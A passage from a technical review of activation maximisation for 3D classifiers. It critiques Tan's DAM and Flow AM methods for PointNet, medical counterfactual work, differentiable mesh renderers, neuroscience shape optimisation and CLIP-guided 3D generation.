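Each change lowers PC-AMS and raises the share of shapes that PointNet classifies as intended. Tan says that $F'$ "dramatically enhances" the results. It raises PC-AMS by 0.57, of which m-IS accounts for about 0.41 and the improvement in FID for most of the rest. CD doesn't change. The success rates differ by nine shapes out of 400, which could easily be chance, so there is no sign that $F'$ helps to reach the intended class.

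This is surprising, given that the gradients of $F$ should be unreliable on noise. Perhaps they are unreliable, but it matters little because the generator is given the class label and can form the object anyway. $F'$ may still make the shapes more realistic or more varied, but neither m-IS nor a small difference in FID is strong evidence for that.

Tan claims that the encoded starting cloud dramatically increases representativeness, again based on m-IS, but the success rate falls from 68.0% to 61.5%. The PDT beats Luo and Hu's generator only on m-IS and is slightly worse on FID, CD and EMD. Tan blames the fully connected layers in the older generator for linking points to one another. Such layers break the symmetry only if they run across several points, so layers that process one point at a time, as in PointNet, preserve it.

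A further test varied the inputs to the PDT's second attention block. The two versions with the highest success rates, 95% and 89.25%, had the lowest PC-AMS, 4.33 and 4.54. Another version succeeded in only 6.25% of cases but scored 5.61, close to the complete method's score. The row that seems to describe DAM's design lists a success rate of 17.75% and a PC-AMS of 5.47, compared with the complete method's 61.5% and 5.68. The row may describe a slightly different network, because it leaves out the original input that the main text adds to the queries and keys. If the network is the same, its success rate varies widely between runs.

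### Generative priors after DAM

Few researchers, if any, seem to have developed DAM further for object classifiers, although suitable generators have become common. *3D Shape Generation* (2025) lists diffusion models for point clouds, meshes, voxel grids and neural fields (networks that represent a shape as a function of position). In principle, a voxel classifier could guide a voxel generator as PointNet guides the PDT. This would require classifier guidance, because classifier-free guidance, which *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration* describes, combines predictions made with and without a label and involves no classifier to explain.

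*Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* uses a similar method for the opposite purpose. It alters the denoising process so that the finished cloud misleads a classifier with as little visible noise as possible. A diffusion prior can therefore keep a shape looking ordinary even when the classifier mislabels it. For the same reason, a realistic shape from DAM is not evidence that the classifier relies on the features a person would notice.

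Generative priors for 3D classifiers are used more in medicine, mostly to produce counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a particular input that the classifier would assign to a different class. *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (2025) extends a method for 2D images to whole CT scans, using the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to an autoencoder's code. The method is close to Tan's AE, but it starts from a patient's scan and aims to change the prediction for that scan. A 3D autoencoder would need more training data and memory than are usually available, so the method encodes and decodes the scan slice by slice with a 2D one. Even then, computing the gradient for the entire volume at once would take too much memory.

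*COGENT* (2026) represents a lung scan as Gaussian blobs and adjusts selected blobs to change the output of Sybil, a network that predicts lung cancer risk. A differentiable renderer passes the gradient from Sybil back to the blobs. The changes stay sparse and local, and medical experts assessed the results. The optimiser can adjust blobs but can't set every voxel freely, and this restriction serves much of the same purpose as the generator in DAM.

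Medical researchers have run into the same attribution problem as Tan. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a counterfactual from a generative model may reflect both the classifier and the generator's biases, and that its realism can hide the evidence the classifier used.

*MiSS* (2026) uses realistic data to explain point cloud classifiers without training a generator. To explain a single prediction, it divides the object into segments and searches for a minimal set sufficient for the predicted class. Deleting the other segments would leave an unnatural object, and the classifier might respond to the damage, so *MiSS* replaces them with patches from a bank of realistic ones. If a chair's back and legs are still enough for "chair" when various patches replace the seat, the seat was not necessary. Testing every possible replacement is infeasible,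 so the method uses a probabilistic criterion that can be checked with a limited number of queries. The patches are also a prior, but a researcher can look through the bank and see exactly what it contributes.

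## Matching intermediate activations instead of using a generator

A generator makes class-optimal shapes recognisable, but it can also add parts that the classifier never uses. In April 2024, three months after DAM, Tan tried to get recognisable shapes out of PointNet without a generator. *Flow AM* returns to activation maximisation (AM) on the point coordinates, but also optimises the shape to activate PointNet's intermediate layers the way real objects of the class do. Tan (2025), in *Do Point Cloud Models Learn Object Contour Features?*, presents the same idea under the name Latent AM and describes it as requiring only the classifier. The shapes are recognisable, but the method also requires real objects, because it matches their average activations.

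### Where scattered points differ from real objects

Plain AM can make PointNet almost certain that a few far-flung points are an airplane. Tan wanted to know whether such a cloud also looks like an airplane to the layers before the output. He recorded the activations of every layer for a test object, for a random object of the same class and for a random object of another class. He then compared the recordings with Spearman's rank correlation,

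$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of neurons and $d_i$ is the difference between neuron $i$'s rank in one recording and its rank in the other. If four neurons have activations of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for one chair and 3.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6 for another, only the last two swap ranks, and $\rho$ is 0.8.

In his dissertation, Tan averages the similarity between pairs of objects' activations over the whole ModelNet40 test set. In the second fully connected layer of both alignment sub-networks, activations are much more similar for objects of the same class than for objects of different classes. The gap is smaller one layer earlier in the first sub-network. Layers that process points separately show little similarity for any pair, which isn't surprising, since the points have no fixed order.

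Tan then compared real objects with plain AM's point clouds and the shapes from his AE autoencoder, both of which PointNet confidently assigns to the right class. In the last two layers of the classifier, the two kinds of synthetic object were about equally similar to real ones. In the alignment sub-networks, AE's shapes resembled real objects about as much as two real objects of the same class resemble each other, while plain AM's clouds resembled them no more than objects of different classes resemble each other.

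He infers from this that these layers learn the contours of objects. But the scattered clouds also differ from real objects in having points far outside the range of PointNet's training data. Such points can supply many of the maxima in max-pooling and disturb every layer after it. The one-point attack by Tan and Kotthaus could test this, because it leaves a real chair's contour intact. If the activations no longer resembled a chair's, the layers would be responding to the stray point. The dissertation doesn't report this test.

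Tan also presents the finding as a counterexample to the view that point cloud networks base their decisions on a few critical points. This can't be right as stated for PointNet, because every fully connected layer in question comes after a max-pooling layer and so receives information only from the points that supply a maximum. But these critical points trace a rough skeleton of the object, so a network that depends on them can still capture much of its outline.

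### The four terms of the loss

Flow AM looks for the cloud $P$ that minimises a sum of four terms. One is the ordinary AM objective with its sign reversed, $L_{AM} = -a_c(P)$, where $a_c$ is the logit of the target class. Another rewards similarity to real objects in selected layers:

$$L_{LA} = -\sum_{l} \alpha_l \cos\big(\bar z_l^{\,c},\, z_l(P)\big).$$

Here $\bar z_l^{\,c}$ is the average activation of layer $l$ over the real test objects of class $c$, $z_l(P)$ is the activation for the current cloud, and $\alpha_l$ is a weight. The cosine compares the pattern of activations and ignores their overall size, so (1, 2) has a similarity of 1 with (2, 4) but only 0.8 with (2, 1). To choose the layers, Tan generates several scattered clouds with plain AM and keeps the layers where the clouds' activations differ most from those of real objects.

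Neither term can move a point that wins no maximum anywhere in PointNet. The continuity term can:

$$L_C = \sum_i \Big|\, B - \big(\min_{j\neq i}\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert + \lVert p_i\rVert\big)\Big| .$$

For each point, the term adds the distance to the nearest neighbour and the distance to the origin, and pushes the total towards the limit of the allowed range, $B = 1$ for ModelNet40. A stray point 1.2 from the origin and 0.3 from its nearest neighbour has a total of 1.5, so the term pulls it inwards and towards that neighbour. A point in the central clump, 0.2 from the origin and 0.05 from its nearest neighbour, has a total of 0.25, so it moves outwards.

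The remaining term, $L_{LR} = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(|p_i| - B)$, is zero inside the legal range and grows with the distance by which a point leaves it. The whole loss is

$$L = L_{AM} + (1-\beta)\,L_{LA} + \beta L_C + L_{LR}, \qquad \beta = 0.1 .$$

The search starts from the average point cloud of the class and runs for 1,000 steps. Tan introduced $\beta$ because the conflict between activation matching and continuity kept the search from converging.

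The formula for $L_C$ suggests why. $L_C$ is nearly zero for 1,024 points spaced evenly over a sphere of radius 0.9, each about 0.1 from its nearest neighbour. It is much higher for a real airplane, because a point in the middle of the fuselage may have a total of only 0.1 or 0.2. The continuity term therefore favours a hollow ball, which activation matching has to reshape into an airplane.

The weights $\alpha_l$ don't follow Tan's rule that a layer with a larger gap gets a larger weight. In the dissertation, each weight is apparently the number of neurons in the layer times a factor, which is 10⁻⁹ for the two layers of the first alignment sub-network, 0.1 for those of the second, and 1 for the classifier's last hidden layer. The first sub-network therefore has practically no influence, even though it showed one of the two largest gaps. The last hidden layer has the most influence, although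 scattered clouds and AE's shapes were about equally close to real objects there. With PointNet's usual layer sizes of 512 and 256 neurons, the last hidden layer gets 77% of the total weight.

The last hidden layer feeds directly into the logits. Matching it to the average chair fixes the pattern of features from which PointNet computes the chair score, and the logit term can then raise the score by strengthening the whole pattern. At a perfect match, the weighted activation term would be about 300, compared with a final logit of around 17. The size of a term doesn't determine the size of its gradient, but with such a large difference, the class score is probably not the main influence on the search. Removing the last hidden layer from the match would show how much the supposed contour layers achieve by themselves.

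### Results on PointNet and PointNet++

Tan compared Flow AM with plain AM on two datasets for PointNet and on ModelNet40 for PointNet++. Lower CD and FID values are better.

| Classifier and dataset | Method | Logit | CD | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | Plain AM | 16.6 | 0.324 | 0.176 |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | Flow AM | 16.7 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| PointNet, ShapeNet | Plain AM | 9.5 | 0.304 | 2.714 |
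| PointNet, ShapeNet | Flow AM | 15.2 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| PointNet++, ModelNet40 | Plain AM | 6.9 | 0.116 | 0.013 |
| PointNet++, ModelNet40 | Flow AM | 15.4 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

Plain AM optimises only the logit, yet Flow AM reaches the same value in the first setting and far higher values in the other two. Plain AM must have stopped at poor local maxima in those two. Its scattered points are therefore not the inputs these classifiers score highest, and a recognisable shape does not have to score lower than an unrecognisable one. The autoencoders had left this question open because their shapes had much lower logits.

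Flow AM's CD of 0.081 on PointNet falls between those of NAED and AED, but all three of Tan's autoencoders have a much better FID. His table omits plain AM started from a real object, which in his earlier study had a CD of 0.085 and an FID of 0.071, nearly the same as Flow AM's. By these measures, Flow AM does about as well as taking a real chair and moving a few of its points. However, Flow AM produces its chair from an almost formless start, a difference that only the pictures show.

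FID is also a questionable measure here because its reference network is a PointNet. When Tan explains PointNet, Flow AM optimises very similar activations to be closer to those of real objects, so part of the improvement in FID follows directly from the method's objective. For PointNet++, the matched layers belong to a different network from the reference, and plain AM has a better FID than Flow AM (0.013 against 0.020).

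CD improves on PointNet++, from 0.116 to 0.049, but the total variation penalty had reached 0.066 without giving recognisable objects. It is also unclear which layers Tan matched, because standard PointNet++ has no alignment sub-networks and the dissertation says only that he again selected layers with a large difference in activations.

The dissertation also gives a different average log-softmax for the L2 decay baseline on ShapeNet, −0.29 instead of −2.9, which is either a correction or a new misprint. The new value would raise the typical class probability from about 5% to 75%, so it is uncertain whether L2 decay usually failed to reach the class. Flow AM's shapes for ShapeNet have a typical probability of 96% in the dissertation.

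### Removing one term at a time

Tan's ablations on PointNet show how much each term contributes. The probabilities in the table follow from his average log-softmax values. A shape is legal if it stays within the dataset's range.

| Version of Flow AM | Logit | Typical class probability | CD | FID | Legal shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 16.7 | 99.8% | 0.081 | 0.077 | 92.5% |
| Without activation matching | 14.9 | 98.6% | 0.209 | 0.114 | 100% |
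| Without continuity | −11.2 | 0.002% | not measured | not measured | 100% |
| Without the range penalty | 17.8 | 99.8% | 0.087 | 0.110 | 5% |

Without activation matching, the shape becomes a sphere, as expected from the continuity term. PointNet still typically gives these spheres a probability of 98.6% for the intended class. A few well-placed points are evidently enough to produce this score, so the logit has little effect on the rest of the shape.

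Removing the continuity term makes most points contract, and PointNet misclassifies every result. The contraction is plausible, since nothing else spreads the points out. The logit of −11.2 is odd, though, because plain AM reaches 16.6 with the class score alone. Something about combining activation matching with the range penalty must have kept the optimisation from reaching the class, but Tan doesn't explain what. Matching activations did not bring out an object's contours without a separate term to distribute the points.

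The range penalty has little effect on appearance or CD. It lowers the logit by about one and raises the share of legal shapes from 5% to 92.5%.

### Real objects as a prior

Tan argues that Flow AM has higher fidelity than a generator, meaning that its shapes reflect the classifier more and the prior less. He writes that all the information is derived from the classifier. But the method uses real test objects for both its starting cloud and its target activations, and either could steer the result towards the right class.

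The starting cloud probably matters less, because it is only a small ball of averaged points and ends up as a sphere without activation matching. But the ball may keep some of the class's proportions, such as being flatter for airplanes than for bottles. A run from random points with all four terms would show how much the starting cloud contributes.

The target activations are a stronger prior because they contain information about how real chairs activate PointNet, which the chair logit alone does not. Matching them is still more faithful to the classifier than using a decoder, which can draw armrests even if no neuron in the matched layers responds to them. Consistent with this, Flow AM's shapes, unlike AE's, lose their structure when Tan disables up to half of PointNet's parameters. But a layer can also respond to features that don't affect the class score, and the matching will try to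 restore those too. The result is therefore closer to the image reconstructions of Mahendran and Vedaldi than to pure AM. It shows what PointNet retains about an average chair, and only partly what makes PointNet classify something as a chair.

Tan acknowledges that the method needs the entire test set. He defends this by arguing that a global explanation should represent the dataset as well as the classifier, and that many AM methods for images also use real pictures. This is a fair reply to the complaint that Flow AM has an unfair advantage over plain AM, but it doesn't support the claim about where the information comes from. The evaluation is also a problem because it measures the distance to real objects of the class, possibly the same ones whose activations served as targets. Taking the targets from the training set and the evaluation objects from the test set would have avoided any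 overlap.

*Dreaming to Distill* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, offers a way to match features without real objects. It generates training images from a finished classifier by matching feature statistics, which can come from the network's own batch normalisation layers. These layers store the mean and variance of each feature from training. A new network trained on images generated from the stored statistics was 84.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Statistics from 100 real images worked nearly as well, giving 83.6% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for one image and 84.5% for 1,000.

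PointNet also has batch normalisation layers, and Flow AM could match their stored means, so that the data it used came from the classifier itself. But those means are averaged over all 40 classes, so only the logit would steer the shape towards a chair. This would be a harder test than the one Tan ran, and more convincing if it succeeded.

### One average per class

Tan names two weaknesses in *Flow AM*: the weights have to be set by hand, and the shapes for a class vary little. The lack of variety follows from the design, since every search for "chair" starts from the same cloud and uses the same target activations.

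An average can also describe an object that doesn't exist. If office chairs strongly activate one neuron and deck chairs another, the averaged target is moderate activation of both. Tan noticed that the airplanes for ShapeNet have less distinct wings than those for ModelNet40, and attributes this to the classifier having learned the shape of the many delta-winged airplanes in ShapeNet. Averaging the activations of delta-winged and straight-winged airplanes could equally have blurred the wings, even if PointNet distinguishes the two types perfectly.

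*VITAL* (2025), a feature visualisation method for image networks, aligns the whole distribution of activations with that of real images, because matching only means and variances oversimplifies it. *Long-Tailed 3D Point Cloud Dataset Distillation* (2026) optimises synthetic point clouds with a feature-matching term and a classification loss, much as Flow AM does, but uses them as a small substitute for a training set. It also clusters features within each class, because treating a class as one distribution can miss the scattered local structure of rare classes. Flow AM could target one cluster at a time and produce a separate shape for each type of chair. The distillation method is also evaluated by how well a classifier trained on its clouds recognises real objects, which would be a useful check on class-optimal shapes alongside CD and FID.

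Flow AM works on only a few classifiers, which is a more serious limitation than its limited diversity. Tan tried several point cloud classifiers and found the gap in intermediate activations only in PointNet and PointNet++. He suspects that later designs add so many engineered features that the boundaries between features disappear. He points out that PointNet-like encoders are still common in autoencoders and diffusion models, but Flow AM can't be used to explain DGCNN or PointMLP, which his generators could handle.

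### Later explanations without a generator

Apart from Tan's own follow-up, work in 2025 and 2026 on explaining 3D classifiers without a generator mostly concerns single predictions. *XAI for Point Cloud Data using Perturbations based on Meaningful Segmentation* (2025) cites Flow AM, but it divides an object into meaningful segments and perturbs them to see which ones the prediction depends on. *InfoCons* (2025) uses information theory to select a critical subset of points that must be faithful to the model's predictions and match human ideas of a coherent part. The second requirement is also a prior, although the method has no generative network.

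*Interpretable point cloud classification using multiple instance learning* (De Vries, 2025) builds the explanation into the classifier. Multiple instance learning treats the cloud as a bag of points with a single label, and the model, PointMIL, learns which points account for that label. PointMIL locates the shape features that distinguish cancer cells by their response to drugs, and it also works on ModelNet40. It explains a decision more directly than a method applied afterwards, but it can't show what an existing PointNet has learned.

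*XSPLAIN* (2026) comes nearest to describing a class. It explains classifiers of Gaussian splats, which are objects made of many small blobs with properties such as size and opacity. It does this by showing prototypes, real examples that strongly activate the same feature, and highlighting the region of the object where that feature is strongest. Pooling features by voxel, which ties them to regions, raised a PointNet's accuracy from 86.5% to 89.9% on one dataset, Toys, but lowered it from 87.3% to 81.8% on another, MACGS. The highlighted region narrows down which part of a prototype matters, but the method can't show a shape that the dataset doesn't contain.

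## Meshes optimised through a renderer

Unlike PointNet and VoxNet, some networks see only pictures of an object, and finding the shape that such a network prefers requires a renderer in front of it. The renderer $R$ turns a mesh with vertices $V$ into a picture taken from camera position $\phi$, and the network turns the picture into an activation $a$. AM then looks for

$$V^* = \arg\max_V \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\,a(R(V,\phi))\,\big],$$

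the mesh whose pictures activate the neuron most strongly on average over the cameras. Researchers have optimised meshes in this way for an image classifier, for a model of neurons in the monkey brain and for networks that match pictures to captions.

### Getting a gradient through a renderer

Rendering a mesh takes two stages. Projection, which is differentiable, computes where each vertex falls on the screen. Rasterisation then colours each pixel according to the face that covers its centre. Suppose a white triangle lies to the left of a black pixel, and one of the triangle's vertices must move 2 pixels to the right for the triangle to cover the pixel's centre. Moving the vertex by 0.1 or 1.9 pixels leaves the pixel black, and at 2 pixels it jumps to white. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so backpropagation gives no indication of which way to move the vertex. As *Unsupervised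 Generative 3D Shape Learning from Natural Images* (2019) points out, ordinary polygon renderers are differentiable with respect to texture values but not vertex coordinates.

In *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017) replace the jump in brightness with a linear change. In the example, brightness changes by 1 over 2 pixels, so the derivative is 0.5. If making the pixel brighter would raise the score, the vertex receives a gradient and moves right. If it would need to be darker, the gradient is zero, because the pixel is already black and moving the vertex can't darken it. The gradient is also zero if another surface hides the place where the triangle would appear.

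The ramp exists only in the backward pass, so the network still receives a normal, sharp picture. The gradient is therefore an approximation, and a small step along it may leave the picture unchanged. *Unsupervised Generative 3D Shape Learning from Natural Images* instead changes the picture itself, using a renderer that extends each triangle slightly beyond its border and blends the extension with whatever lies behind it, so pixels near an edge change gradually.

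### 3D DeepDream

Kato and colleagues used their renderer for a 3D version of DeepDream, the technique that exaggerates whatever a network detects in a picture. They minimised

$$-\lVert f(R(m,\phi))\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $m$ is the mesh with its textures and $f$ is the output of a middle layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The search started from two standard test models, a bunny and a teapot, and changed both the vertices and the textures. Each step used four pictures from random directions, and the search stopped after 1,000 steps. The bunny grew a nose and eyes on its face. The teapot's spout expanded into the face of a bird, and its body came to resemble a bus.

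The objective for these shapes raises the whole layer's activation and has no target class. Its gradient weights each feature by that feature's current value, so a feature at 3 gets three times the weight of a feature at 1. The optimisation therefore amplifies what GoogLeNet already detects in a teapot, and the result doesn't show which shape GoogLeNet would score highest for a class such as bird.

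It is also unclear how much of the bird comes from the shape of the mesh rather than its texture. The optimiser, Adam, typically changes each value by no more than about one step size per update. The step size was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for vertices and 10⁻² for textures, so over the whole run a vertex coordinate could change by roughly 0.05 and a texture value by roughly 10. If the teapot was two units wide, 0.05 would be 2.5% of its width. Kato and colleagues also rendered without lighting, so a bulge in an evenly coloured area facing the camera would not change any pixel. The vertices could affect the score only by changing the outline or shifting the texture. A run with a fixed, uniform texture would have shown what the shape contributes, but the paper doesn't report one.

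The objective has no regulariser. The original mesh, the small steps and the early stop keep the result close to a bunny or a teapot. For a different task, reconstructing a mesh from a single photograph, Kato and colleagues did add a smoothness penalty,

$$L_{sm} = \sum_i (\cos\theta_i + 1)^2 ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two faces that meet at edge $i$. The penalty is zero when every angle is 180 degrees, which means that the surface is flat.

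### Texture without shape

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) also shows feature visualisations on a 3D bunny, but its method keeps the bunny's shape fixed and optimises only the texture, the image that covers the surface. Each step renders the 3D model from a random angle, computes the gradient at every pixel and passes it back to the matching place in the texture. This avoids the seams and inconsistently scaled patterns that appear when one optimises a flat image and wraps it around the model afterwards.

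Since the vertices never move, these pictures are no evidence of which shapes a network responds to most strongly. Mordvintsev and colleagues mention that others could explore optimising vertex positions, which Kato and colleagues had already done.

They also found that each step improves one view without regard to the others, a difficulty that affects shapes as well. When they transferred the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* to a model, stars appeared in every view. They got better results by keeping a running average of the style over recent views.

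### Shapes for model neurons in area V4

The most careful attempt to optimise shape alone comes from neuroscience. *Beyond Pixels* (Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues, October 2025) deformed meshes to maximise the predicted responses of neurons in V4, an area of the macaque's visual cortex that responds to curvature, texture and other cues to 3D shape. A model predicted each neuron's response from the features of a ResNet-50, an image classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes. Elumalai and colleagues didn't show the optimised shapes to a monkey, so the shapes are evidence about this model.

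The search starts with a flat sheet or a sphere. A fixed camera views it from above, with a light close to the camera and a plain grey background. Each picture is scaled to a norm of 25, so the search can't raise the response by increasing contrast alone. Erhan and colleagues fixed the input norm for the same reason in the original version of activation maximisation.

Each vertex $v$ moves by a weighted sum of offsets:

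$$\Delta v = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_k \, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v - c_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right).$$

The points $c_k$ are control points on the mesh. The search adjusts each point's offset $\delta_k$, which sets the direction and size of the pull, and its scale $\sigma_k$, which sets how far the pull reaches. A single control point with an upward offset of 0.5 and a scale of 0.2 raises the surface into a smooth bump rather than a spike. A vertex at the control point rises by 0.5, one 0.2 away rises by 0.30, and one 0.6 away rises by less than 0.01.

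In the experiments, however, every vertex was also a control point. With that many overlapping bumps, the formula can produce practically any movement of the vertices, including a spike. It makes smooth changes easier to reach but doesn't forbid rough ones, so Elumalai and colleagues added four penalties to the loss:

$$L = -f(I) + \lambda_{lap}L_{lap} + \lambda_{edge}L_{edge} + \lambda_{area}L_{area} + \lambda_{arap}L_{arap},$$

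where $f(I)$ is the predicted response to the picture $I$.

| Penalty | What it measures | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{lap}$ (Laplacian) | squared distance from each vertex to the average of its neighbours | spikes and roughness |
| $L_{edge}$ | variance of the edge lengths | uneven stretching |
| $L_{area}$ | variance of the triangle areas | collapsed triangles |
| $L_{arap}$ (as rigid as possible) | the part of each edge perpendicular to its original direction | turning edges |

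The fourth penalty, $L_{arap}$, discourages edges from turning away from their directions in the starting mesh. An edge of length 0.1 adds nothing if it doubles in length but keeps its direction, and adds 0.01 before averaging if it keeps its length but turns by 90 degrees. Forming a steep slope on a flat sheet requires turning edges, so the penalty favours shallow relief even where the neuron would respond more strongly to a deep fold. Elumalai and colleagues chose the four weights by grid search, but report neither the values nor how they compared the settings.

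Unlike Tan's point cloud studies, this work tested its method on cases with known answers. One test replaced the neuron with a Chamfer loss and deformed a sphere into the bunny and a torus into the teapot. This shows that the deformation formula can produce complicated objects. A torus is a sensible starting shape for the teapot because moving vertices can't create the hole in its handle.

The other test used simulated neurons that respond best to a Gabor pattern, a patch of soft-edged stripes. The search recovered the stripes and came close to the maximum response of 1. For one simulated neuron that responded equally to stripes in any position, different random starts correctly produced stripes in different positions. This is good evidence that the search finds the right picture but weaker evidence that it finds the right shape, because the target was a flat pattern that the mesh had to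 imitate with its shading.

Elumalai and colleagues hand-picked V4 neurons whose preferred images already looked like geometric shapes. The optimised meshes closely resembled these images but produced lower predicted responses. Elumalai and colleagues attribute the gap to texture, because V4 neurons respond to texture as well as shape and the method optimises neither texture nor colour. That is plausible, but the four penalties also lower the achievable response. Running the search with weaker penalties, or with an optimised texture, would separate the two explanations. Because the neurons were hand-picked, the results also can't show how common a preference for 3D shape is in V4.

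For comparison, they also applied VGGT, a network that reconstructs 3D points from images, to the preferred images. It produced no meaningful 3D structure, so optimising an image and then converting it to 3D was not a substitute for optimising the mesh.

A finished mesh can be turned and relit, which is impossible with an optimised image. For one neuron, unit 521, the predicted response tolerated moderate rotations. It was highest under nearly frontal light, especially from the upper right. The curved surface remained visible under almost every light, but only some of the shadings activated the neuron strongly, so the model neuron evidently responds to a particular pattern of light and dark rather than to the curve alone.

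The preferred light direction may also depend on which of two equally good meshes the search found. With a light next to the camera, a shallow dome and a shallow bowl of the same depth look almost identical, because brightness depends on how steep the surface is and not on which way it slopes. If the search starts from a flat sheet, the four penalties are also the same for both shapes. When the light moves to the upper right, it brightens the upper-right side of the dome but the lower-left side of the bowl. If the search had found the mesh mirrored in depth, unit 521 would probably have responded most strongly to light from the lower left. Repeating the lighting test on the mirrored mesh would show whether this is true.

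### Surfaces that no camera sees

With a single camera, the gradient can shape only the side of the mesh facing the camera. The underside of the sphere in *Beyond Pixels* can't affect the response, so the penalties and the starting mesh determine its shape. This also limits the rotation test, because a large rotation brings into view surfaces that the search never optimised, and a weak response to them is little evidence about the neuron.

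Random cameras force the object to work from many directions, which makes it harder to exploit a trick that works from only one, such as a flat front with nothing behind it. But they cover only the range of angles they are drawn from. *CLIP-Mesh* (Khalid, Xie and colleagues, 2022) samples cameras from all around the object at elevations between 0 and 100 degrees, with only about 3% above 50 degrees. A table optimised this way would get plenty of gradient for its legs, little for the middle of its top and none for its underside.

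Even a visible surface may be undetermined. When Kato and colleagues trained their reconstruction network on outlines alone, it sometimes produced very rough surfaces, because roughness hardly changes an outline. Adding a smoothness penalty made the back of a computer monitor look more natural, but slightly lowered the measured accuracy over the whole dataset.

Averaging the score over views also favours meshes that repeat a high-scoring feature, since nothing in the objective rules them out. Suppose a network gives a cat's face a score of 10 and the back of its head a score of 4. Seen equally often from the front and the back, a normal cat averages 7, while a cat with a second face on the back of its head averages 10.

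A shape optimised for an image network provides different evidence from one optimised for PointNet. PointNet takes geometry as input, so if moving a point raises the score, the network is responding to that change in geometry. An image network takes pixels, and a fold in the surface, a painted stripe and a shadow can all produce the same pixels. Fixing the texture rules out the painted stripe, and varying the light helps to distinguish the fold from the shadow. The result still depends on the renderer, and a plain grey mesh is an unusual input for a network trained on photographs.

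### Multi-view object classifiers

A multi-view classifier trained on rendered CAD models avoids the mismatch between renderings and photographs. In *Multi-view Convolutional Neural Networks for 3D Shape Recognition* (2015), the network processes 12 pictures of an object separately, pools their features and classifies the result. A differentiable renderer would allow gradients of the "chair" score to reach the mesh's vertices, but nobody seems to have published meshes optimised to maximise a class score for such a network.

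*MVTN* (2020) includes a differentiable renderer for meshes and point clouds in the classifier, but uses the gradient to learn where to place the cameras for each object. With the cameras and the network's weights fixed, one could use the same gradient to move the vertices instead.

Su and colleagues' multi-view network was 95.0% accurate with shaded pictures and 93.6% accurate when they trained it on black-and-white silhouettes. Outlines thus carry most of the information it needs, so an optimised chair might have a convincing outline but arbitrary hollows. With one picture per object, the network was already more accurate than VoxNet and PointNet, and with four it was nearly as accurate as with twelve.

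The pooling could also cause trouble because it takes the maximum of each feature over the views, as PointNet does over points. A view that supplies no maximum contributes no gradient, so the search might optimise how the object looks from only two or three directions. The nearly invisible changes that fooled the voxel-and-view hybrid could also arise here, though a mesh with few vertices and a fixed grey surface would leave less room for them.

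### Image-text models

Researchers have optimised far more shapes through CLIP, a network trained on about 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity between these lists measures how well the picture matches the text. Maximising this similarity for the text "a chair" is AM with a caption in place of a class neuron. Most of this work aims to produce usable 3D models, but its failures show what CLIP scores as a good match.

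*Text2Mesh* (Michel, Bar-On and colleagues, 2021) scales a given mesh to a box of size 1, then colours it and moves its vertices in or out by at most 0.1. Simply maximising the CLIP similarity between pictures of the mesh and the text gave noise that scored highly. The method avoids this by predicting the changes with a small network, which favours smooth solutions, and by randomly cropping and distorting the pictures. Without the crops and distortions, the result had nothing to do with the text.

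Michel and colleagues also tested shape and colour separately. Changing only the colours gave about the same CLIP similarity as changing both, because the method painted on shading that looked like relief. Changing only the geometry produced dents that cast shadows in the right places. For a "Batman" figure, a deep hollow in the chest formed the bat symbol. When the method was given a flat plane to decorate instead of a candle, it painted on the plane and still achieved a high similarity. CLIP's score is therefore poor evidence that an object has the right shape. Michel and colleagues suggest using the method to examine CLIP's biases, but they don't do so themselves.

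Khalid and colleagues start from a sphere with 600 vertices and let the search change its shape much more freely. Without constraints, the mesh became tangled, and CLIP's score often rose because of small details painted on the surface rather than changes in shape. They added a Laplacian penalty and varied the camera's distance and field of view, which encourages changes to the vertices. They also trained a generative model to predict CLIP's output for a matching picture. The finished objects are recognisable, but these additions bring in a good deal of outside information.

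In *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, Lee and Chang (2022) optimised the density and colour of a voxel grid instead of a mesh, without a generator or 3D data. They compared several versions of CLIP. Two versions built on ResNets gave noisy objects with vague traces of the prompt. Two smaller vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, gave more coherent objects, but the largest, ViT-L/14, gave noise again. Lee and Chang suspect that ViT-L/14 relies too heavily on texture. The procedure was otherwise largely the same, so the differences must come mostly from the networks. Few other 3D comparisons vary the network while holding the priors nearly constant.

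A second version of CLIP was also tested on whether it could match each object to its prompt, using 153 prompts. The version that had guided all the objects in the table was ViT-B/16. Dream Fields, an earlier method, represents the object with a neural network.

| Method | Matched by ViT-B/16, the guide | Matched by ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Dream Fields | 93.5% | 59.8% |
| Voxel grid, optimised directly | 90.9% | 83.0% |
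| Voxel grid, predicted by small networks | 98.7% | 88.2% |

A large drop means that the search found features that the guiding network accepts and the other doesn't. Such an object is a failure as a usable model of a honey jar, but those features are part of what ViT-B/16 has learned, so a prior that removes them makes an explanation of that network less faithful. A small drop doesn't prove that the geometry is correct, because the two versions of CLIP may make the same mistakes. All the methods failed on the geometry of animals such as cats and zebras, and Lee and Chang link this to the repeated patterns on several sides that the Dream Fields paper had described.

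Lee and Chang propose their method as a rough visual test of whether an image-text model has learned the structure of objects. When the result is poor, however, it is hard to tell whether the model lacks this knowledge or the search failed to bring it out. When they used image distortions without a penalty that favours a solid ball at the centre, the gradient almost vanished and the scene stayed empty, even for prompts that worked well with the penalty. *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024), a survey, concludes that even with such measures, CLIP guidance tends to favour textures and patterns from the prompt, often at the expense of consistent geometry. One remedy it describes is to start the search from a shape supplied by a 3D prior.

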